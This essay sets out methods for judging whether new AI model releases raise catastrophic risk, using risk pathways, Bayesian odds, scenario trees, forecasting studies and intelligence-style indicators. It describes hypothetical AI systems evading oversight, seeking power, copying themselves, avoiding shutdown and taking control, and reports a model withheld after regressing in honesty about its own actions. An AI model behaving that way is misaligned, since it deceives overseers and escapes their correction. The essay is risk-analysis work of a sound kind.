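# Reading AI releases against catastrophic risk pathways as they happen

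## Releases, risk pathways and what a mapping must say

Artificial intelligence (AI) developers now release new models every few weeks, and people immediately judge what each one means for catastrophic risk. Some conclude that a pandemic, a crippling cyberattack or a loss of human control has become more likely, while others conclude that such fears seem exaggerated. A real-time reading is a judgement of this kind made within about 30 days of the release. Companies and governments decide who may use the model before much of the evidence that could settle the question arrives.

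Readings of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, launched on 3 September 2026, diverged widely. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) That evening, Horne (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* that Astra was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, collected reactions that ranged from awe to "We are fucked". Others were disappointed just as quickly. Latent Space, another newsletter, reviewed one set of independent benchmark results in which Astra cost 75% more per task than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and scored worse on several tests, although its hallucination rate fell from 92% to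 51%. One user judged it 5 to 10% better for general purposes.

Some readers held both views. On launch day, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry's claims, called the model impressive and its robustness unknown, and added, "I doubt the world is ready" (Marcus, 2026, *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*). Commentators had split in much the same way in April over Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which Newport discussed in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*. The two camps were mostly not contradicting each other, because they were judging different things, such as cost per task, which matters to a customer, and hacking ability, which matters to someone who runs a power grid. Few of them named the catastrophe they had in mind or the situation they were comparing the model with.

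### What a release is

A release makes a model, a feature or a set of weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) available to the public, selected partners or the developer's own staff. Internal access counts because staff can use a strong model, or lose control of it, long before customers see it. *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models* (Morales, November 2026) relayed a report that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic considered some unseen models too powerful to release, and that researchers were still looking for ways to contain them.

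One model can therefore have several releases. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners on 26 June 2026. It limited the preview at the request of the US government, according to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). OpenAI then released the model to the public on 9 July. The second release gave more people access but did not require the model to have become more capable.

Headlines often fail to distinguish between a model's capability, who has access to it and what safeguards apply. In Anthropic's launch of 9 June 2026, access and safeguards varied while the underlying model stayed the same. The company released that model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to everyone, with classifiers (separate AI systems that screen requests) that hand most questions about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group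 of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic also planned a version for biology researchers, with the biology safeguards lifted and the cybersecurity safeguards kept. A statement that "the model" can write exploits is true of the model underlying all three versions, but only the vetted users of Mythos 5 could use it without the cybersecurity safeguards.

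Less than three months earlier, Anthropic had held that no existing safeguards were good enough for this class of model, as Axios noted in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The capability had not fallen since, but Anthropic had built safeguards that it now trusted. How far others should trust them was uncertain. An outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreak (a method that defeats the safeguards across the board) in over 1,000 hours, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first test. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts that the US government then asked Anthropic to restrict both models because of their hacking ability, and that Anthropic suspended and later restored them. By November, organisations could apply for the less restricted version through verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Introducing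 Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Capability also depends on context, prompting and the tools connected to the model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) calls the existing frameworks for anticipating misuse immature, partly for this reason. On launch day Astra scored 63% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, and 99% with a different harness, the software that connects a model to its task. Anyone who judges a release by a single score has to ask which set-up a user or an attacker will have.

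### Five pathways

A risk pathway is a stated chain of events that leads from an AI capability or deployment to a catastrophe. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) counts harms such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order as catastrophic, and breaks each pathway into a hazard, an event and a consequence. Analysts can draw the chain in more detail as a scenario tree, in which each event, or node, has a probability conditional on the events before it. Five pathways cover most of the arguments that follow a release.

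Biological or chemical misuse starts with a model that can help to design or produce a dangerous agent. Someone with harmful intent gets past the safeguards, makes the agent and releases it, and the harm outpaces the medical response. According to Chin, AI contributes through uplift, meaning that it makes steps on a known route easier. In 2025 researchers still disagreed over whether language models alone gave much uplift, but the case was clearer when they were combined with specialised biological tools. By June 2026 Anthropic was no longer certain that blocking a narrow set of bioweapons questions was enough. Its Mythos-class models had outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's shell, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for this task.

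In a large-scale cyberattack, a model finds and exploits software flaws, an attacker obtains the model, the attack reaches critical infrastructure, and the operators cannot restore service before many people suffer. AI agents could in principle carry out the entire digital part. The evidence for the first step already seems strong. Axios reported that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows. The later steps are less certain because the damage depends on the target.

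Loss of control over AI systems can be sudden or gradual. In the sudden form, a very capable system pursues goals its developers did not intend, evades oversight and gains enough power that nobody can stop it. In the gradual form, which can happen even if no single system misbehaves, organisations hand one task after another to AI, human labour is displaced, and people end up without the income or influence to change course.

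Runaway acceleration of AI research begins when models do more and more of the work of building their successors. Each generation then arrives sooner, until testing and safeguards can't keep up with the models' capabilities. Chin treats this as a step within sudden loss of control. It should be a separate pathway because research can speed up without any system escaping control, and faster research also leaves less time to prepare for misuse. Axios reported that Astra was the first OpenAI model for which other models played a significant role in supervising training. That is quite relevant to this pathway, though it has little bearing on bioweapons.

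The fifth pathway is a race between developers or states. A release convinces a rival that it is falling behind, the rival cuts testing or loosens safeguards to catch up, and each of the other four pathways becomes more likely. Between states, rivalry can also raise tension until a minor incident starts a war. Timing alone is weak evidence of a race. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about new models, noted that OpenAI released two models about an hour after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. An hour is too short to build or test a model, so at most OpenAI moved the launch date in response.

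The same release can look quite different depending on which risk pathway it is assessed against. Most coverage of Claude Mythos Preview concerned hacking, but Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) argued in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that policymakers should treat it mainly as a case of loss-of-control risk. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) found that a later version of Astra was very intelligent but poor at working out what the user wanted and apparently misaligned. He considered the model both a letdown and a danger for this reason, and called the mix a "nightmare combination" at a time when AI research is close to being automated.

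### Evidence and cause

A release can bear on a pathway in two ways. It can be evidence of something that was already true, for instance that progress is faster than people had thought. It can also change the world, by giving someone a tool or provoking a rival.

A release can be bad news as evidence of what AI can do and still reduce risk through its direct effects, or the reverse. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was bad news as evidence, because it showed that a developer had a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it would not sell it openly. Other developers would presumably get there too. But the release itself may well have lowered the risk of a large cyberattack, since Anthropic gave the model only to defenders and maintainers of critical software, who could repair flaws before attackers had anything comparable. The claim that the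 programme has helped to secure important software comes from Anthropic itself. By contrast, a mediocre model with openly published weights would suggest that progress is slowing, but would still give every user a tool that its developer could not take back.

Evidence can also come without a public release. Pearl (2026) reported in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* that OpenAI cancelled the model's planned October 2026 launch because it had regressed in honesty about its own actions and in asking for permission. Customers never got a new tool, but the episode is still evidence that a newer model can behave worse than an older one, which is a bad sign for the loss-of-control pathway. It is also evidence that a leading developer will give up a launch date over safety, which is mildly reassuring about the race.

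Keeping the two apart also prevents double counting. Anyone who had studied GPT-5.6 during its June preview had little more to learn about its abilities when it went public in July, but still had to judge the effect of letting millions of people use it.

### Updating on what a release reveals

For the evidence, the right tool is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use in terms of odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The rule is:

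odds after the observation = odds before the observation × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

In an invented example, an analyst gives a 20% probability to the hypothesis that an attack run largely by AI will shut down a large utility for a week within two years. A new model then completes a simulated break-in that all earlier models failed. The analyst thinks such a result had a 60% chance of appearing by now if the hypothesis is true and a 20% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 60/20 = 3, so the odds go from 1:4 to 3:4 and the probability rises to about 43%. If the model had failed, the ratio would have been 40/80 = 0.5 and the probability would have dropped to about 11%.

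The calculation does not depend on how impressive the result looks. If nearly everyone had expected a model to pass by this date, with chances of 90% and 75% under the two possibilities, the ratio would be only 1.2 and the probability would rise from 20% to 23%.

An indicator is something observable whose presence changes the probability of a node, as the simulated break-in does here. A trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, that obliges someone to act when it is met. For example, a developer might commit to restricting access once a model passes that test. Company thresholds like OpenAI's "Critical" level are triggers. An indicator can be strong enough for an analyst to revise a belief but far too weak to justify a trigger.

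The causal part, which Bayes' rule does not cover, needs a comparison between the world with the release and the world without it. The situation chosen for comparison is the baseline, and the risk that the release adds relative to it is the marginal risk. Suppose the developer in the example gives its model only to defenders, and the analyst judges that their repairs will bring the 43% down to 38%. The baseline here is a world in which the model exists but nobody outside the company uses it. The release's marginal risk is then minus five points, although the discovery had raised the analyst's estimate by 23.

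How much risk a release adds depends heavily on the baseline. Fable 5 gives an attacker substantial help compared with no AI at all. But when its classifiers catch a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and because that model was already on the market, the attacker gains almost nothing compared with the day before Fable 5's launch. Almost all the added risk on the cyberattack pathway therefore comes from requests the classifiers miss.

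### What a complete mapping contains

A mapping connects a release to a pathway. A complete mapping must name the pathway, the node affected, the direction of the change, its size, the baseline, the mapper's confidence, and the observation that would reverse the mapping. Without the node, a claim is almost impossible to check, because catastrophes are rare and a pathway may take years to play out. If the size is missing, a change from 1% to 1.1% sounds the same as one from 1% to 10%.

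The headline of Fadilpašić (2026), *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, added that the company had released the model anyway. Many readers probably concluded something like "Astra makes a catastrophic cyberattack more likely". The table rewrites that claim as an analyst might have on 4 September 2026, using illustrative probabilities.

| Part | The claim rewritten |
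|---|---|
| Pathway | Large-scale cyberattack |
| Node | A criminal group without state backing breaks into the control network of a large utility by the end of 2027 |
| Direction | Up, as evidence of faster progress. As a cause, about neutral while OpenAI keeps the strongest hacking functions for trusted testers |
| Size | Likelihood ratio of 1.5, which takes the node from 10% to 14% |
| Baseline | The same world with GPT-5.6 Sol still OpenAI's strongest model |
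| Confidence | Low. The ratio could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.5, which gives 11% to 22% |
| Observation that would reverse it | Outside testers, with the safeguards off, find that Astra completes fewer realistic break-ins than GPT-5.6 Sol |

Confidence is low because of the date. Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* called launch day the worst day to evaluate a new model, and Marcus complained that enthusiasts, but not sceptics, had received Astra in advance. The size of the ratio also depends on what the analyst already knew. Fadilpašić reported that OpenAI had paused Astra a month earlier after it triggered safety protocols, and the ratio should be closer to 1 for anyone who knew about that pause.

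Stated this way, the claim is specific enough for a critic to dispute. Another analyst might accept the node but argue that Astra's greater resistance to jailbreaks, which Horne also reported, makes the causal effect slightly favourable. The higher cost per task matters only if it would deter this kind of attacker, and the lower scores on tests of office work do not change any row of the table.

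## Writing the pathways down as a scenario tree

A break-in at a large utility becomes a catastrophe only if the intruders cut power to millions of people and the operators cannot restore it for weeks. An analyst who thinks a release has made break-ins more likely also needs an estimate of how often a break-in leads to such an outage, which a scenario tree supplies. It is best to draw the tree before the release, because someone who has just watched an impressive demonstration can easily imagine it leading to disaster.

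### Building a tree

The analyst first has to define the end event precisely enough that two people who disagree about AI would later agree on whether it had happened. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) defines extinction as a fall in the world's population below 5,000 before 2100, with AI as a proximate cause.

The analyst then works backwards from the end event, asking what must have happened just before it, and what before that, until the chain reaches something that AI can do now or may soon do. Each step needs a date and a checkable threshold, which can be difficult to set. One expert told McCaslin and colleagues to watch for a "warning shot" in which AI takes away many people's control over their own lives in some administrative domain. The researchers turned this into a list of events, any one of which would count as a warning shot if it happened by 2030.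 For example, AI systems in one country might freeze the assets of at least 1% of the population for a year, or keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens from voting in a national election.

The last task is to give each step a probability conditional on the steps before it. The table shows these probabilities for an invented pathway. Its end event is a cyberattack by the end of 2028 in which AI does most of the work and at least ten million people lose electricity for two weeks.

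| Step, by the end of 2028 | Probability if all earlier steps happen |
|---|---|
| An evaluator reports that a model can break into a realistic copy of a grid operator's control network without human help | 80% |
| A hostile group gains the use of such a model without effective safeguards | 50% |
| The group uses it to break into a real grid operator's control network | 40% |
| The intruders cut the power to at least ten million people | 25% |
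| The outage lasts at least two weeks | 25% |

Multiplying the five figures gives 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.01, or 1%. The 40% probability of a break-in assumes that a hostile group already has the model. Estimated from today, the probability of such a break-in is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 16%.

Every step also has a "no" branch, and some of these still lead to the blackout by another route. For example, a state might attack with a model of its own that no outside evaluator has seen. The analyst draws that route too, and adds up the probabilities of all the routes that end in the blackout.

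### Three ways of drawing a pathway

Chin's pathway models are flowcharts without probabilities. Each follows a single scenario from hazard to harm and is mainly useful for showing where someone could intervene. For cyberattacks, a developer can limit the model's hacking ability, defenders can strengthen their networks, and operators can prepare to contain the damage. An analyst can place a release on such a chart but cannot use it to calculate how much the risk has changed. Some boxes are also impossible to monitor, such as the "event" entry for geopolitical risk, which reads "Could be triggered by any event".

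Engineers in nuclear power and aerospace do attach numbers. Their method, probabilistic risk assessment, gained prominence during the Apollo programme. They trace the sequences of failures that could end in, say, damage to a reactor core, and combine the failure rates of the parts into a probability for the whole. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, carried the method over to AI. Their assessors use event trees, which run forward from a capability to its possible consequences, and fault trees, which run backward from a harm to the conditions it requires. In a simple case they multiply three terms:

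P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse)

A neural network has no parts with known failure rates, and it can fail in ways that no engineer has listed. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing its risk to modelling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running. They therefore use nine likelihood bands instead of exact probabilities. The highest band covers odds from 1:1 to 1:10, and the lowest covers anything rarer than one in a trillion. Assessors choose a band and one of six severity levels, and a fixed table converts the pair into a risk level from 0 to 9.

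Test results serve as evidence for individual steps. If red-teamers (testers who play the attacker) got past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, the assessor would check how closely the test resembled real conditions, then count the result as partial support for an estimate of how often real attackers would succeed. When team members disagree, they compare their reasons and then record the highest remaining estimate. This guards against underestimating a risk but pushes the totals upwards. In 2025 the method's workbook was still an early version in its first user tests, so the case for the method rests more on its record in other industries than on results with AI.

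The Forecasting Research Institute developed a simpler alternative, the conditional tree. Its nodes are indicators, events that would change a forecast of the end event whether or not they are steps towards it. For example, a forecaster may think extinction more likely if AI revenue doubles every two years, even though rising revenue does not itself kill anyone. Interviewees grasped the basics of the method in about ten minutes. It also handles routes that nobody has thought of better, because the probability of the end event if an indicator does *not* occur includes all of them.

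### How the conditional trees study worked

From May 2022 to October 2023, McCaslin and colleagues tested whether interviewing experts would produce better indicators than the questions people already forecast online. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk (risk to humanity's survival or long-term future) and three superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting competitions. They found the experts through recommendations, and the group tended to be worried about AI, with 13 of the 21 putting the probability of extinction through AI by 2100 above 10%.

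Each interview lasted about an hour. The interviewee first gave a probability of extinction, then named events at least 10% likely that would change it considerably, usually one for each of three successive dates. The researchers had planned to use 2030, 2050 and 2070, but these years didn't suit people who expected fast progress, so they let interviewees choose their own. They offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions. A separate team of writers turned the interview notes into 75 forecasting questions.

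Eight superforecasters, all of whom put the risk of extinction at 1% or less, then spent about a minute on each question. The researchers used these quick answers, along with rankings by colleagues who stood in for the experts, to choose 11 questions for closer study. They picked two of the 11 at random from the bottom half to check the screening, and later restored two that it had eliminated, which brought the total to 13. The same superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each of these. Eleven worried experts, who had less time, each answered three or six questions chosen at random. On average, the superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25% and the experts put it at 17%.

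### What an indicator is worth

An indicator is valuable if it has a fair chance of occurring and would change the forecast considerably if it did. Value of information combines the two. Suppose that the end event has a probability of 5%, that an indicator event has a probability of 13%, and that the end event would have a probability of 20% if the indicator occurred. The 5% must be the weighted average of the two branches:

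5% = 13% × 20% + 87% × *x*

The first product is 2.6%, which leaves 2.4% for the second, so *x* = 2.4/87, or about 2.8%. The risk would quadruple if the indicator occurred and fall by almost half if it didn't.

The next step is to measure how much uncertainty the answer removes. For an event with probability *p*, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is 50% and zero when the outcome is certain.

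- Before the answer: 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475.
- If the indicator occurs: 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16.
- If it does not: 0.028 × 0.972 = 0.027.
- Expected variance after the answer: 0.13 × 0.16 + 0.87 × 0.027 = 0.044.

The variance falls by about 0.0034, or 7% of 0.0475. The reduction is small even though the indicator can quadruple the risk, mainly because the indicator will probably not occur. If its probability were 1% instead of 13%, and the risk if it occurred were still 20%, learning whether it occurred would remove only about 0.5% of the variance.

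McCaslin and colleagues used the same procedure but measured uncertainty with entropy, −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*). On that measure, the indicator in the example removes about 12% of the uncertainty. They called the result the percentage of the maximum value of information, where 100% would mean that the indicator removes all uncertainty about the end event.

The arithmetic also shows when a forecaster's beliefs are inconsistent. If the forecaster had given the end event a 50% chance when the indicator occurs, that branch alone would contribute 6.5%, more than the 5% for the end event overall. Forecasters in the study often made this mistake at first, and the survey software asked them to revise. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, an essay on the technique, treats such mismatches as useful. In its example, an expert starts at 10%,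 thinks through one related event and arrives at 13%.

### Which indicators scored best

The table lists the five interview questions that the superforecasters found most informative, then the two that the experts found most informative. The figures are average percentages of the maximum on the entropy measure.

| Indicator | Latest date | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the global response does little to prevent a repeat | 2050 | 6.34% | Not asked |
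| AI systems shut many people out of money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts judge extinction-level pathogens feasible soon and at low cost | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| AI investment is high, alignment looks very hard and politicians pay too little attention | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
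| No AI exists that is both generally capable and aligned (reliably acting as people intend) | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |

The superforecasters also rated ten popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold Markets. The highest-scoring of these, on whether OpenAI would announce that it had solved the alignment of superintelligence, scored 0.28%. Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten. Among questions with a 2030 date, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but with so few questions and forecasters the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.10).

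The ninefold advantage probably overstates what interviews alone achieve. Most of the 13 questions had already been screened for the quality being compared, partly by the same superforecasters, while the researchers chose the platform questions for their popularity. Individual respondents also determined much of the ranking. One superforecaster gave only a 0.5% chance that AI would shut many people out of money and voting, but would have raised the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. That answer alone put the question near the top. No difference between any two questions was statistically significant within either group. The screening also failed to predict the experts' views. One of the two questions that the researchers had drawn at random from the bottom half, on AI that buys goods by itself, came second among the experts' 2030 questions.

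The study is therefore good evidence that people can find better indicators by looking for them, but weak evidence about which indicators are best. In August 2024 the institute opened four of the highest-scoring indicators to the public through Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series that also collects forecasts of extinction if each indicator occurs and if it does not.

### Why the same news moves people differently

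Superforecasters and experts often disagreed about which events mattered. The Forecasting Research Institute studied why in a companion project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), using an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, and 11 worried experts read, forecast and argued. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31.

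The sceptics and the worried group barely converged. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe through AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%, although many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments. One of the best near-term indicators they found would, on average, close about 5% of the gap between the groups when it resolves in 2030.

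The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said demonstrations would change their views, above all the development of lethal technologies and AI systems that sought power in harmful ways. The worried group cared most about whether alignment research progressed or failed. Both groups also cared whether METR, an independent evaluator, or a similar body would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. A positive finding would confirm for the sceptics what had been only theory, while a negative one would reassure the worried group because AI would have progressed for years without the danger appearing.

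Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities make up most launch-day news, but they turned out to be weak indicators for settling the disagreement. Both groups already expected AI to outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried. They differed over what would follow. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. A release that shows rapid progress towards powerful AI may bring its arrival forward, but it mostly confirms a step both groups had accepted and does little to settle their disagreement about the later steps.

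The direction of an update can be uncertain. The experts in the conditional trees study thought extinction was more likely if AI shut many people out of money and voting. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that such a shock might frighten governments into action and so reduce the risk. The researchers replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that the worried participants in the adversarial collaboration, many of whom were the same people, would lower their estimates after warning shots that killed many people or did great damage. A warning shot is evidence that AI is dangerous and also leads people to take precautions, and a node with a single probability does not separate the two effects.

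### Fitting a release into a tree

No product launch could settle any of the seven indicators in the table above, because they concern deaths, revenue over several years, the state of expert opinion or the condition of the world in 2070. A release might make two or three of them somewhat more likely, for instance if a new model gave unexpected help with designing viruses. The METR question is more closely tied to releases, because tests of a single model could settle it.

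A release can change the estimate more for the invented blackout pathway, since its first two steps concern what models can do and who can use them. Suppose that evaluators report, a week after a launch, that the new model can break into the copy of the control network. The probability of the first step goes from 80% to 100%, and that of the end event from 1% to 1.25%. The increase is small because the analyst already expected the result, though it may dominate the news. Now suppose that the developer also publishes the model's weights, and that the probability of a hostile group using such a model goes from 50% to 90%. The probability of the end event then rises to 2.25%, an increase four times as large as the one from the evaluators' report.

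A societal indicator in a conditional tree is further removed from any launch, so a launch-day result is weaker evidence about the end event. In the earlier example, where the indicator has a probability of 13%, suppose that a model has a 60% chance of passing some test on launch day if the indicator is going to occur and a 20% chance if it is not. A pass raises the probability of the indicator to 31% and that of the end event from 5% to about 8%. A failure lowers the probability of the end event to about 4%. Learning the result removes roughly 0.7% of the end event's variance, a tenth of what learning the indicator itself would remove. Even a perfect test could not remove more than the indicator's 7%, as long as the test is related to the end event only through that indicator.

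One remedy is to add, near the start of the tree, smaller nodes that a release can settle within weeks, provided they distinguish between the branches. These nodes make the tree more responsive but do not raise the upper limit.

Speed is a separate problem. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that a thorough assessment can take too many resources for urgent decisions, and 13 questions at 20 minutes each would take a forecaster over four hours. A tree is therefore most useful in the first month if it already exists and the analyst only has to revise a few numbers. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest that organisations decide beforehand what should prompt a revision, such as a major model update or the discovery of a new exploit.

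### Missing branches, dependence and false precision

A tree leaves out whatever its makers failed to imagine, and a release that matters only through a missing branch will look harmless. Wisakanto and colleagues try to limit these gaps by working forward from capabilities and backward from harms, and by systematically checking a list of what a system can do, what it knows and what it can reach. An analyst can also add a branch for "all other routes" with its own probability. The total risk estimate then includes routes nobody listed, but the added branch doesn't show which release should change that estimate.

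What people leave out also depends on whether they start from disaster or from survival. As one reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out, the worried group's first argument was that survival requires many things to go right. Someone who lists five steps to disaster at 40% each gets a risk of 1%, while someone who lists five safeguards that must all hold, at 90% each, gets 41%. Both multiplications are correct, so the difference must come from the assumptions. Drawing the tree both ways will at least show which ones.

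Dependence between nodes can produce much larger errors. In the conditional trees study, superforecasters estimated how much each of four leading indicators would multiply the risk of extinction. The average estimates were 23.2 for mass deaths, 13.4 for the loss of access to money and voting, 2.4 for the shutdown of a power-seeking AI and 1.9 for feasible pathogens. If the indicators were independent pieces of evidence, all four together would multiply the risk by about 1,400, taking the group's 0.25% estimate far above 100%. When McCaslin and colleagues later asked seven of the superforecasters about all four at once, the answer was 10.7. Single extreme answers inflate the separate averages, and two forecasters had raised their starting estimates about fourfold in the meantime, but much of the gap probably arises because the indicators overlap. If AI has killed a million people, for example,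 developers have probably already shut down a dangerous system.

One can ask forecasters about combinations directly, as McCaslin and colleagues did. Four yes-or-no questions have 16 combinations, which is manageable, but ten have 1,024. The adversarial collaboration did not measure these correlations. *The promise of conditional forecasting* also points out that two questions can be almost the same question for one person and quite separate for another. Someone who thinks in terms of general institutional competence will expect a government to handle two different crises equally well or badly, while someone else will judge each crisis by itself. A tree that suits one forecaster may therefore mislead another. For larger trees, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probability of an event can depend on several others, though someone still has to supply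 the probabilities.

Multiplying many steps also makes rough guesses look exact. The blackout pathway comes to 1%, but it would be 2.5% if every figure were a fifth higher and 0.33% if every figure were a fifth lower. Likelihood bands avoid this false precision, but they are too coarse to show the effect of most releases. A rise from 10% to 14% is large for one launch, yet it stays within the top band used by Wisakanto and colleagues.

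Comparing the tree before and after a release works better. In the blackout example, the proof of capability multiplied the risk by 1.25. That factor is the same whatever the probabilities of the later steps, as long as the release does not affect them. Estimates of a release's relative effect can therefore be much more reliable than estimates of the absolute risk.

Some people distrust long chains of reasoning. In the discussion of the adversarial collaboration, one commenter suggested that worried people rely on them because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain how it would happen, while a sceptic can point to the past. Another commenter agreed that this was probably right, but replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are still usually wrong, and that their failure to persuade forecasters with good records is strong evidence against them. A tree helps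 here mainly because a critic can reject a single step and see how much of the conclusion still holds.

### Detailed stories as an alternative

Some forecasters write a story instead. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, follows a fictional company called OpenBrain as it automates its own research. Chinese spies steal the weights of one of its models, the race between the United States and China intensifies, and the company has to choose between pressing on and slowing down. The story has a separate ending for each choice, so it is close to a tree with one main fork, although the probabilities for particular milestones are in separate forecasts.

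A story can show feedback that a tree represents poorly, such as when the theft speeds up the race, the race shortens the time for testing, and worse testing makes the next model more dangerous. A story also gives readers dated, concrete events to compare with the news.

Each detail added to a scenario makes it more convincing but less likely to come true as a whole. If twenty independent details each have a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 12%. Defenders of such scenarios answer that nobody should expect all the details to come true, and that the scenarios are meant to show one way the pathway could unfold without gaps. Chin uses fiction this way in the flowchart for sudden loss of control, which follows an invented scenario in which a superintelligent AI creates bioweapons and builds drones. Chin grants that some readers will find the exact route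 unrealistic.

A model that arrives on a story's schedule supports the story's pace of progress, but it is much weaker evidence for the ending, which also depends on what governments, rivals and the AI systems themselves do later. Matching a new release to a month in the story is therefore weak grounds for expecting the following months to come next. It is safer to use the story as a source of nodes. The theft in *AI 2027*, for example, becomes a node once someone gives it a deadline, a standard of proof and a probability, and then estimates the probability of the end event with the theft and without it.

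## Choosing indicators and testing whether they discriminate

Most nodes in a scenario tree are hard to observe directly. Thieves who copy a model's weights keep quiet about it, and a developer that is losing control of a system may not know it. So analysts watch for indicators, and the useful ones have likelihood ratios well above or below 1. Intelligence services worked on the same problem for decades, because they could rarely see an enemy's decision to attack but could often see the preparations.

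### Where indicator lists come from

Their method, indications and warning, took shape in the United States during the Cold War. Cynthia Grabo, who worked on strategic warning for the US government, described it in a classified handbook in the 1970s and in an unclassified version, *Anticipating Surprise* (2002). Analysts list the steps that an adversary would probably take before a war, such as moving ammunition forward, and then look for them. Grabo called such a step an indicator while analysts only expected it, and an indication once they had information that the adversary was taking it. She drew the steps from logic, historical precedent, the adversary's military doctrine, and its conduct in recent wars and crises. Lists for AI rest mostly on logic and laboratory experiments, because no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe whose early stages anyone could study.

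A long list can also hide the item that matters. Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) separates signals, which point to a particular danger, from noise, the irrelevant or conflicting clues around them. In 1941 US codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages, including one in which Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu which ships lay in which part of Pearl Harbor. Tokyo was asking about ships in other ports too, and much of the other evidence pointed to an attack on South-East Asia or the Soviet Union, so the message stood out less then than it does in hindsight. In Wohlstetter's account, the Americans had enough relevant material but far too much that was irrelevant. Readers of a system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model, face a similar problem when it describes dozens of odd behaviours.

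*Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), a collection of articles written for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986, describes a method called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ch. 8). Analysts write the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then ask how well each item fits each hypothesis. An item that fits all of them equally well does not help analysts choose among them. A fever, for example, shows a doctor that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness.

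Heuer also used the case of Iraq in 1993, after the United States had bombed its intelligence headquarters. Saddam Hussein's public statement that he would not retaliate was worthless as evidence, since he might have made it whether or not he planned to. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents abroad were informative, because they were more likely if Iraq was planning an attack. In Bayesian terms, the statement had a likelihood ratio of about 1 and the broadcasts had a ratio above 1. A developer's launch-day assurance that it takes safety seriously usually has a ratio of about 1 too.

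### Seven indicators of loss of control

In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, written for the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) apply indications and warning to AI. They define loss of control as a state in which a system departs from its authorised limits and its operator can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the results. Like Grabo, they use "indicator" for a behaviour that could in theory signal movement towards that state, and "indication" for a documented case of it, in a laboratory or in real use. Their list of indicators draws on four closed meetings with AI companies, safety organisations and academics in 2025, as well as interviews and two crisis simulations.

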